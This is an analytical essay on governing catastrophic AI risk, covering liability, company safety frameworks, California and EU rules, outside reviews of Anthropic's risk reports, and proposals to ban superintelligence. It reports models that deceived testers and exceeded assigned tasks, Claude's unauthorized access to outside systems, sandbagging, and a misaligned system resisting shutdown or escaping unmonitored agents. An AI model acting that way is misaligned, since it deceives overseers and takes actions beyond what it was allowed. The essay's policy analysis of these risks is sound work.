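| Who can hold the decision-maker to account? | Customers, courts, regulators and shareholders | Only people who act beforehand |

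So nobody can transfer the risk or revise the plan afterwards. People can still avoid, reduce or accept the risk. When the bank's board accepts $30 million of bad loans, most of the loss falls on shareholders, who can sell their shares or replace the board. But a company that accepts a risk of extinction does so for billions of people who have no such remedy.

Monitoring keeps much of its value if someone acts on the results before the first critical try. Many possible AI disasters fall between the two columns. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month might cost more than any company could pay, but people could still investigate it and change the law.

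ISO 31000 allows a company to make humanity's survival one of its objectives. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Such an objective becomes difficult to pursue when it conflicts with the company's financial interests.

### What the company loses and what everyone else loses

Suppose a company worth $500 billion can gain $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 0.1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion in harm, roughly a year's output of the whole world. Because of limited liability, the shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Their expected loss is

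0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion,

while society's is

0.1% × $100 trillion = $100 billion.

The release looks excellent to the shareholders but terrible to everyone else, because 99.5 percent of the possible harm would fall on people who don't make the decision. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. On these figures, the company can expect to profit from the release until the chance of disaster reaches about 4 percent. But if that profit were the only benefit, the world would be better off without the release at any risk above 0.02 percent.

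The calculation leaves out the executives' own risk of death. Suppose one of them owns 1 percent of the company and so stands to gain $200 million. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, a 0.1 percent chance of her own death amounts to an expected loss of only $10,000. Even if she valued her life at $10 billion, the danger would outweigh her gain only once the risk passed 2 percent, a hundred times the limit for society. Fear of death gives executives a reason to be careful, but an executive who considers only her own death is counting just one of the eight billion lives at risk.

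Customers' benefits also count. If people get $50 billion more value from the model than they pay for it, the total benefit is $70 billion, and the release is still a bad bet for society. If they get $90 billion more, the total is $110 billion, and the release is worthwhile in expected value. In that second case, a company that had to pay for all the harm but kept only its own $20 billion would refuse to release a model that society should want. Making companies pay for every harm can therefore make them too cautious as well.

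Competition might lead even executives who cared about everyone equally to release a dangerous model. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that, if it holds back, a rival will release an equally dangerous model. Its own release then adds only a tenth of the danger, or $10 billion in expected harm, which is less than its $20 billion gain. But if the rival reasons the same way, both release their models, each counting only $10 billion of expected harm as its own, and the world faces at least $100 billion in expected harm. The argument for release also depends on the 90 percent figure, which each company has a reason to overestimate.

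Dario Amodei sees competition as an opportunity. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He said this works far better when that company is at the frontier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety rules after Anthropic had, which is some evidence for his view. But staying at the frontier means keeping up with the fastest rival, which makes it harder to slow down when safety requires it.

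### Liability and insurance

Liability law usually deals with externalities by making whoever causes harm pay for it. But a court cannot collect more than a company has, and even when the company survives, its payments can fall far short of the damage. In 1984, a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant, settled the claims five years later for $470 million and stayed in business.

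Insurance has a similar limit. An insurer can cover 100,000 houses because they will not all burn down in the same year, but a global catastrophe would produce all the claims at once. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, hold less than $1 trillion in capital worldwide, under a hundredth of the loss in the example. Nuclear power posed a smaller version of this problem in the United States, where the Price-Anderson Act has capped what reactor operators owe for an accident since 1957. Operators now share the cost up to a limit of about $16 billion.

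For smaller harms, insurance can still make AI safer. An insurer that must pay for an AI system's errors has a reason to inspect the system and charge careless companies more. Inspections and higher premiums may prevent some failures that would otherwise have grown.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company had risked. If *n* such accidents happen for every catastrophe, then to cover the whole risk in the example, each accident would have to cost the company an extra

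$100 trillion / *n*.

Since the company can pay at most $500 billion, this works only if there are at least 200 accidents for every catastrophe. The proposal could work well for dangers that give plenty of warning, but it would do little about a misaligned system that behaves well until it can win.

### The companies' own rules

AI companies have tried to fill some of the gap themselves with safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

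All three require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff test for abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" also cover harmful manipulation. For some AI research abilities, the company reviews large internal uses as well as public releases.

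In the standard cycle, testing is the analysis step and safeguards reduce the risk. The weakest part is avoidance, which here means delaying or abandoning a model. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

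Both companies can therefore use the argument about rivals. The best reason to allow this is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence to a careless one. But a rule that a company can relax when competition gets tougher is weakest when people most need its protection.

Häggström has a more basic objection to these frameworks. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. Relying on the tests also means assuming that a model will not deceive the testers, although a tendency to deceive is among the things they most need to find. Häggström calls this reasoning largely circular. He wants to require developers to show that a model's risk is small before they deploy it.

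This objection applies less to tests of what a model can do than to tests of its goals, since researchers can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Even so, outside assessors have had little confidence in the companies' plans for the worst outcomes. Grey and Segerie reproduce the grades the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their preparations against existential risk, and the highest was Anthropic's D.

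### From capabilities to risks

A capability threshold does not specify how much danger is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies specify this explicitly by setting risk thresholds, like those regulators use for reactors and aircraft. Each threshold is a probability and severity of harm above which an activity is not allowed. Unlike an ordinary corporate risk appetite, these thresholds cover harm to society, such as deaths or economic damage, and exclude the company's own financial and legal risks.

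A company could use such a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing the estimate with the threshold. Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are too unreliable for this comparison to determine the company's decision. They prefer to use the risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds.

Suppose, for example, that terrorists make ten serious attempts a year at a biological attack, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Suppose also that a regulator allows a new model to raise the yearly chance of an attack by no more than one in 100,000. Let *u* be the proportion by which the model would raise each attempt's chance of success without safeguards, and *b* the share of that effect that safeguards block. The model meets the limit if

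10 × 1/100,000 × *u* × (1 − *b*) ≤ 1/100,000,

which is the same as *u* × (1 − *b*) ≤ 0.1. Without safeguards, the company could release a model that makes success up to 10 percent more likely. If the safeguards block 90 percent of the effect, it could release one that would otherwise double the chance of success.

The company now has something to test, such as how much better novices do on harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. It also has a reason for where it put the threshold. But nobody knows the true number of attempts, and if there are 100 a year instead of ten, the limit on *u* × (1 − *b*) falls to 0.01. For loss of control, there are no past attempts to count.

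Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for executives to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that its risk is acceptable after all. Such a limit also lets a company adopt better safeguards as they appear without changing its goal. But they warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. NASA's managers estimated the risk of a space shuttle failure to be a thousand times lower than their engineers did.

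Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. This division of work is right because, although companies know the most about their models, that knowledge does not entitle them to decide how much danger other people should bear.

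### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes parts of the voluntary system compulsory. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

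Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. These rules help outsiders hold companies to account before a disaster. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

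A company can also keep two sets of rules. Calvin criticized Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define in advance which risks they would accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if a model meets their criteria. In many cases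 they must also bring in independent evaluators. The companies still write the criteria, but the European Commission can ask whether they are adequate.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of the $20 billion gain in the invented example. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. A fine of that size would still leave most of the gain, but the Commission can also restrict a model or have the company withdraw it, which would remove much more of the gain.

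Both laws have an important advantage over liability for a catastrophe, because regulators can punish a company for breaking a safety rule before anyone gets hurt. The penalty does not depend on whether the company could pay for a disaster or whether anyone would survive to sue.

### OpenAI abandons a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,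 and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model's main selling point was therefore also part of what made it unsafe.

The decision is good evidence that a company can give up a planned release for safety, even while its competitors keep releasing models. It also shows that internal testing can find serious problems before the public does.

However, this was not an especially severe test of OpenAI's restraint. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company would have much more to lose by holding back a model if a rival were about to take the lead and it had no replacement coming. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the results itself, and outsiders could not have forced it to reach the same decision. Finally, its staff could act on the deception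 only because they had noticed it, and a model that deceived them more skillfully might have passed.

Abandoning a release does not remove the risk of using the model inside the company. Ray quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model is "in the company" or with users.

### Outsiders check Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. In its 186-page August 2026 report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity specialists.

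In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behavior. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that people would prevent catastrophic harm. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and Anthropic had its model Claude review the assessment.

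Words like these cover a wide range of numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that a model is misaligned in this way and that the safeguards would fail is

1% × 40% = 0.4%.

If "very unlikely" means 0.1 percent, the result is 0.04 percent. The chance of catastrophe is lower than that, because the model would also have to be able to cause one and try to.

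In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

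A model's limited ability can't provide lasting reassurance, because the company is working to make its models more capable. Experience has a similar weakness. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) based some of its confidence on the weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had been in use without a major incident. Such a record is weak evidence that a model capable of taking over would be safe.

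METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion. The finding about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

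The terms on which METR works are less reassuring. For the October review, the researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. METR had much more access for its November work, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment.

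Amodei has promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because the evaluator METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority matters most, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR's published criticism shows that outsiders without legal powers can still find and report weaknesses, but Anthropic decides whether to act on them.

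### Where the organizational approach helps

Despite these limits, there is a good case for building on organizational risk management. It now covers more than an organization's own losses. NIST explicitly counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. It also advises organizations to safely stop developing or deploying an AI system when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. A company that followed this advice would be doing much of what campaigners want. But the advice is voluntary, and each organization decides when it has managed the risks well enough.

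Companies also know things that regulators cannot easily learn. Their engineers train the models, see failures first and can often fix them the same day. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for finding risks from misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. Company-wide assessments require access to the company's internal systems and staff who understand them.

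Good internal management also matters because catastrophes often begin as ordinary lapses. At Bhopal, the plant's refrigeration system was off on the night of the leak, and a flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. A checklist and a manager willing to stop work can catch such faults. Managers had a similar opportunity before the Challenger disaster, when their engineers warned them.

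AI companies have had comparable lapses. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an instance of agents running with access to sensitive resources but without monitoring or restrictions. Recognizing and fixing these mistakes doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, but if a misaligned system ever tries to escape, its chances may depend on whether someone left monitoring off.

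Treating every failure as an ordinary lapse is risky, however. After Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Engineers can correct a misconfiguration quickly, but if a model's goals also contributed to the failure, correcting the settings won't change them. A company selling a product has a strong reason to prefer the explanation that implies a cheaper fix.

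## What should governments do if some mistakes cannot be undone?

Unlike companies and outside auditors, governments can forbid a project, inspect it without its owner's consent and hold every competitor to the same rules. Miotti recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that by June 2026 the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both. The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

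People who believe some AI mistakes would be irreversible disagree about what governments should do. Some would ban superintelligence, some would let companies build more powerful AI if they get official approval, and others would put most of the effort into helping society withstand failures.

### Banning superintelligence

Miotti called for a prohibition in September 2026 because, as his June essay argues, no technical solution in sight would keep people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. A ban that worked would guard against the error that testing can't rule out, trusting a system that behaves well only until it can take control. It would do much less about today's models. Terrorists could still misuse them, and offices could keep handing work over to them.

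Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 members of the British Parliament had asked the government to back Alex Sobel's bill, and that the government had said a ban was not the right approach. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Reason objects that Senator Bernie Sanders's American bill defines superintelligence by traits that, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has.

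A detailed draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is designed to avoid this problem. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

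| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

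### How inspectors would check

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Large data centers use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

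Under the draft treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and give inspectors physical access to large clusters. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so a secret cluster of the maximum size would reach the prohibited level after

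10²⁴ / (16 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or two years at full speed. At a more realistic half speed, it would take four. The same cluster could pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, however, so the limit on chips would not by itself enforce the approval rule for medium-sized models.

Better training methods would weaken the limits further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would achieve as much as one 243 times larger would today. They would therefore also restrict research, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. But satellites can't detect a better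 method two researchers work out on paper, so this is the least convincing part of the plan.

### What if one country defects?

The coalition would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, its members could use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues say that a country outside the treaty that built even one superintelligence would be as dangerous as "a mass thermonuclear exchange", and that others must treat it that way. The draft includes a way to settle disputes before anyone acts, but enforcing a ban as if the danger were that great could still cause a war, especially if the defector had nuclear weapons.

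The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly encouraging as a model for a ban on superintelligence. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. The world could tolerate those four failures, but if supporters of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, a ban with the same record would have failed completely. Miotti also notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that shows restraint by countries that already have the weapons, whereas he is asking governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence at all.

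A country that broke the treaty might also need little time to build superintelligence, because the treaty would leave existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that decommissioning the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more. They chose a milder plan that governments might accept and that would keep current AI available. They also expect that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a rival's secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

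An imperfect ban could still reduce the risk. Suppose that open development carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and that a ban has a 30 percent chance of failing. If it failed, a secret project would carry a 20 percent risk, because it would be rushed and no outsider could check it. The overall risk under the ban would be 6 percent, 4 percentage points lower than under open development. The ban would be worthwhile if the benefit of that reduction outweighed the added danger of war and the ban's other drawbacks.

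A lasting pause would depend on whether the United States and China both took part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) website argues that China would probably negotiate, because it wants to look responsible and its leaders worry about AI and social stability. This reading of China's interests is plausible, but it isn't evidence that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

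Thomas Larsen and his co-writers on the AI 2027 scenario want to slow AI development without stopping it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen suggests spreading the work over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. That would leave more time to correct mistakes, but there would still be a first attempt at which failure could not be undone.

### Permission with inspection

Requiring official approval takes the final decision on releasing a model away from the company that profits from it, and applies the same rule to its rivals. The Elders favor common safety standards and want the United States and China to start negotiating them. In their September 2026 principles, they say that international cooperation is "not to slow progress" but to make AI safe. Mary Robinson, a member of The Elders, had signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a prohibition on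 superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. These positions are compatible if the prohibition lets developers continue with other kinds of AI.

Suppose that one model in 50 would be catastrophic, and that government evaluators catch nine in ten of those. The risk from each release falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over 35 releases falls from about 51 percent to about 7 percent. But this assumes the evaluators succeed where the company failed. A model that could fool the company's tests might also fool the government's, and official approval would then make people trust it more. Approval requirements could also protect large companies from smaller competitors that can't afford the paperwork. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) says governments should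 take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as an excuse to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with China.

Robinson and Üzümcü appeal to the record on nuclear weapons, and The Elders add the ban on chemical weapons. Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states have declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators later found its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Eliminating most of a chemical arsenal saves lives even if some remains, but a single hidden superintelligence project could be enough to cause harm that cannot be undone.

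Inspection can fail in two opposite ways, and both happened in Iraq. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons program, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. After the first failure, governments gave inspectors wider access. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn in this way, so AI inspectors would need that access from the start, along with a way to settle doubts before anyone resorted to force.

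### What the United States has agreed and proposed

American policy has moved towards inspection, but mostly through voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a set of them with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". This may confuse debates about banning superintelligence in the usual sense, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

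Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against. The audits could still uncover careless practices, but the accord does not address the most important error, which is a company breaking a promise when competition gets tougher.

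Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its power to block models.
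- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A model can do damage inside the company before then, as the first route to catastrophe shows.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

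The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with an irreversible error, because its evaluators could see a model before release and the government could slow the whole industry. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. METR measured that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, the length would grow 32-fold before those measures start.

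None of the three was law on December 4, 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the chances of strong legislation, but Trump could veto it. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

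### Building resilience

Both bans and approval rely on someone recognizing danger in advance. Aaron Wildavsky distrusted that approach, and in *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked "trial without error", the demand that people show something to be harmless before they try it. He argued that the demand, taken literally, would forbid everything, because nobody can know how everything will turn out. With fewer trials, people learn less and keep dying from old dangers because nobody finds anything safer. Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it somewhere else, where people may be less used to it.

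A ban on superintelligence could stop researchers from studying somewhat stronger models, from which Paul Christiano expects them to learn a great deal. It could also drive development into secret military programs, which Bostrom lists among the dangers of a badly designed pause.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and call societal resilience the most neglected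 defense against AI risks.

Resilience protects against many errors that nobody foresees. Hospitals that can work without their computers will cope better with a cyberattack, whether a criminal, a foreign army or a misaligned model is behind it. Offices whose staff can still do the work themselves can cancel a contract with an AI supplier, which helps guard against the gradual loss of influence. Better vaccines also protect people from natural diseases, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if the fears about AI proved mistaken.

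One objection to relying on resilience is that it only works if people survive and still have the power to recover. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, such as biological weapons. Even where defense eventually wins, AI could attack power grids and hospitals before anyone has finished protecting them. Scher and colleagues therefore consider resilience worthwhile but insufficient.

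Resilience can't repair a completed takeover, but it can make an attempt less attractive. Suppose a misaligned system does better by resisting shutdown only when its chance of getting free is above about 11 percent. It would resist at 20 percent, but comply if stronger defenses cut that chance to 10 percent. Its goal wouldn't have changed, though, and a more capable successor might get past the same defenses. Resilience gives people more time before the first critical try, but they still have to use that time to solve the alignment problem.

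Defending networks can also create a new danger. If the cheapest way to defend every network is to put AI agents in charge of it, society becomes harder to hack but depends more on all of those agents behaving well.

### Who gains from talk of survival?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction are harmful. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan argues that company leaders who predict disaster present themselves as the only people able to prevent it. If everyone's survival is at stake, public deliberation begins to seem optional. He says politicians are neglecting warehouse workers timed and fired by software, and moderators traumatized by the material they review to train AI filters.

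This is a good reason not to let companies write the rules, but the same warnings support rules that companies would hate. Miotti uses them to argue for a ban, and the MIRI treaty would stop the industry's main project. O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is mixed too. One of his main examples is an executive order on AI from President Biden, which Trump had revoked almost a year before the essay appeared. Another, the EU's AI Act, also regulates present harms, as he acknowledges.

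Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. They trace part of this danger to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Under that definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe because it never fully developed its technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, noting that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories to which Bostrom's approach belongs. They want researchers to study extinction separately from theories about the best possible future, and to give the public more say.

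Their objection does not weaken the case against risking the lives of people now alive, since almost everyone objects to being killed. But it does matter for deciding what to give up, because someone who thinks a world without superintelligence would be a permanent tragedy will accept more danger to avoid a long ban than someone who would be content in that world.

### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

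*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the critics' complaint. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how much those outcomes would matter.

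Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was statistically uncertain. In every group of the third experiment, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

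In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. O'Sullivan's worry is closer to what happens when legislators have time for only one bill, or when funders choose between research projects, and the experiments don't show that. Participants also read only a few headlines, and did so long before the alarm of autumn 2026. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". For governments, that means checking separately whether work on one danger takes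 staff and money from work on the other.

### Controls that never end

A government that tries to prevent one irreversible mistake could make another. Bostrom's stable world regime would use surveillance to prevent its own overthrow, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require some of the same methods. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument supports choosing a ban over an unregulated race, but gives much less reason to choose a ban over a system of approvals that needs fewer of these powers.

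The surveillance might also have to spread. If training methods kept improving threefold each year despite the restrictions on research, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection, reaching a single chip after about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers or accept that the ban no longer worked. Scher and colleagues propose such tight restrictions on research partly to avoid the first outcome.

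Ending the controls could also be difficult. The treaty's governing council would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new decision. If lifting the ban counts as a new decision, either country could block it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years. But if success with weaker systems can never prove that a stronger one is safe, a cautious council might never lift the ban.

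The danger of permanent control accumulates over time, as the danger from repeated releases does. If a ban removed a 10 percent risk of extinction but had a 0.2 percent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance of tyranny would be about 6 percent after 30 years and would pass 10 percent after 53. Anyone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would prefer no ban to one that lasted that long.

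An expiry date would help, since governments would have to keep renewing the powers, but it isn't a complete solution. Governments can remove the date, as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 when they extended its original 25-year term indefinitely. A ban that people still needed could also expire because two governments had quarreled over something else.

### Steps that several camps accept

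People who disagree about a ban can still agree to learn from accidents. Wildavsky's argument depends on people finding out about errors, and the MIRI plan would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency between countries. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023), who is skeptical of global control, wants developers, governments and professional bodies to keep sharing information. California already requires companies to report serious incidents.

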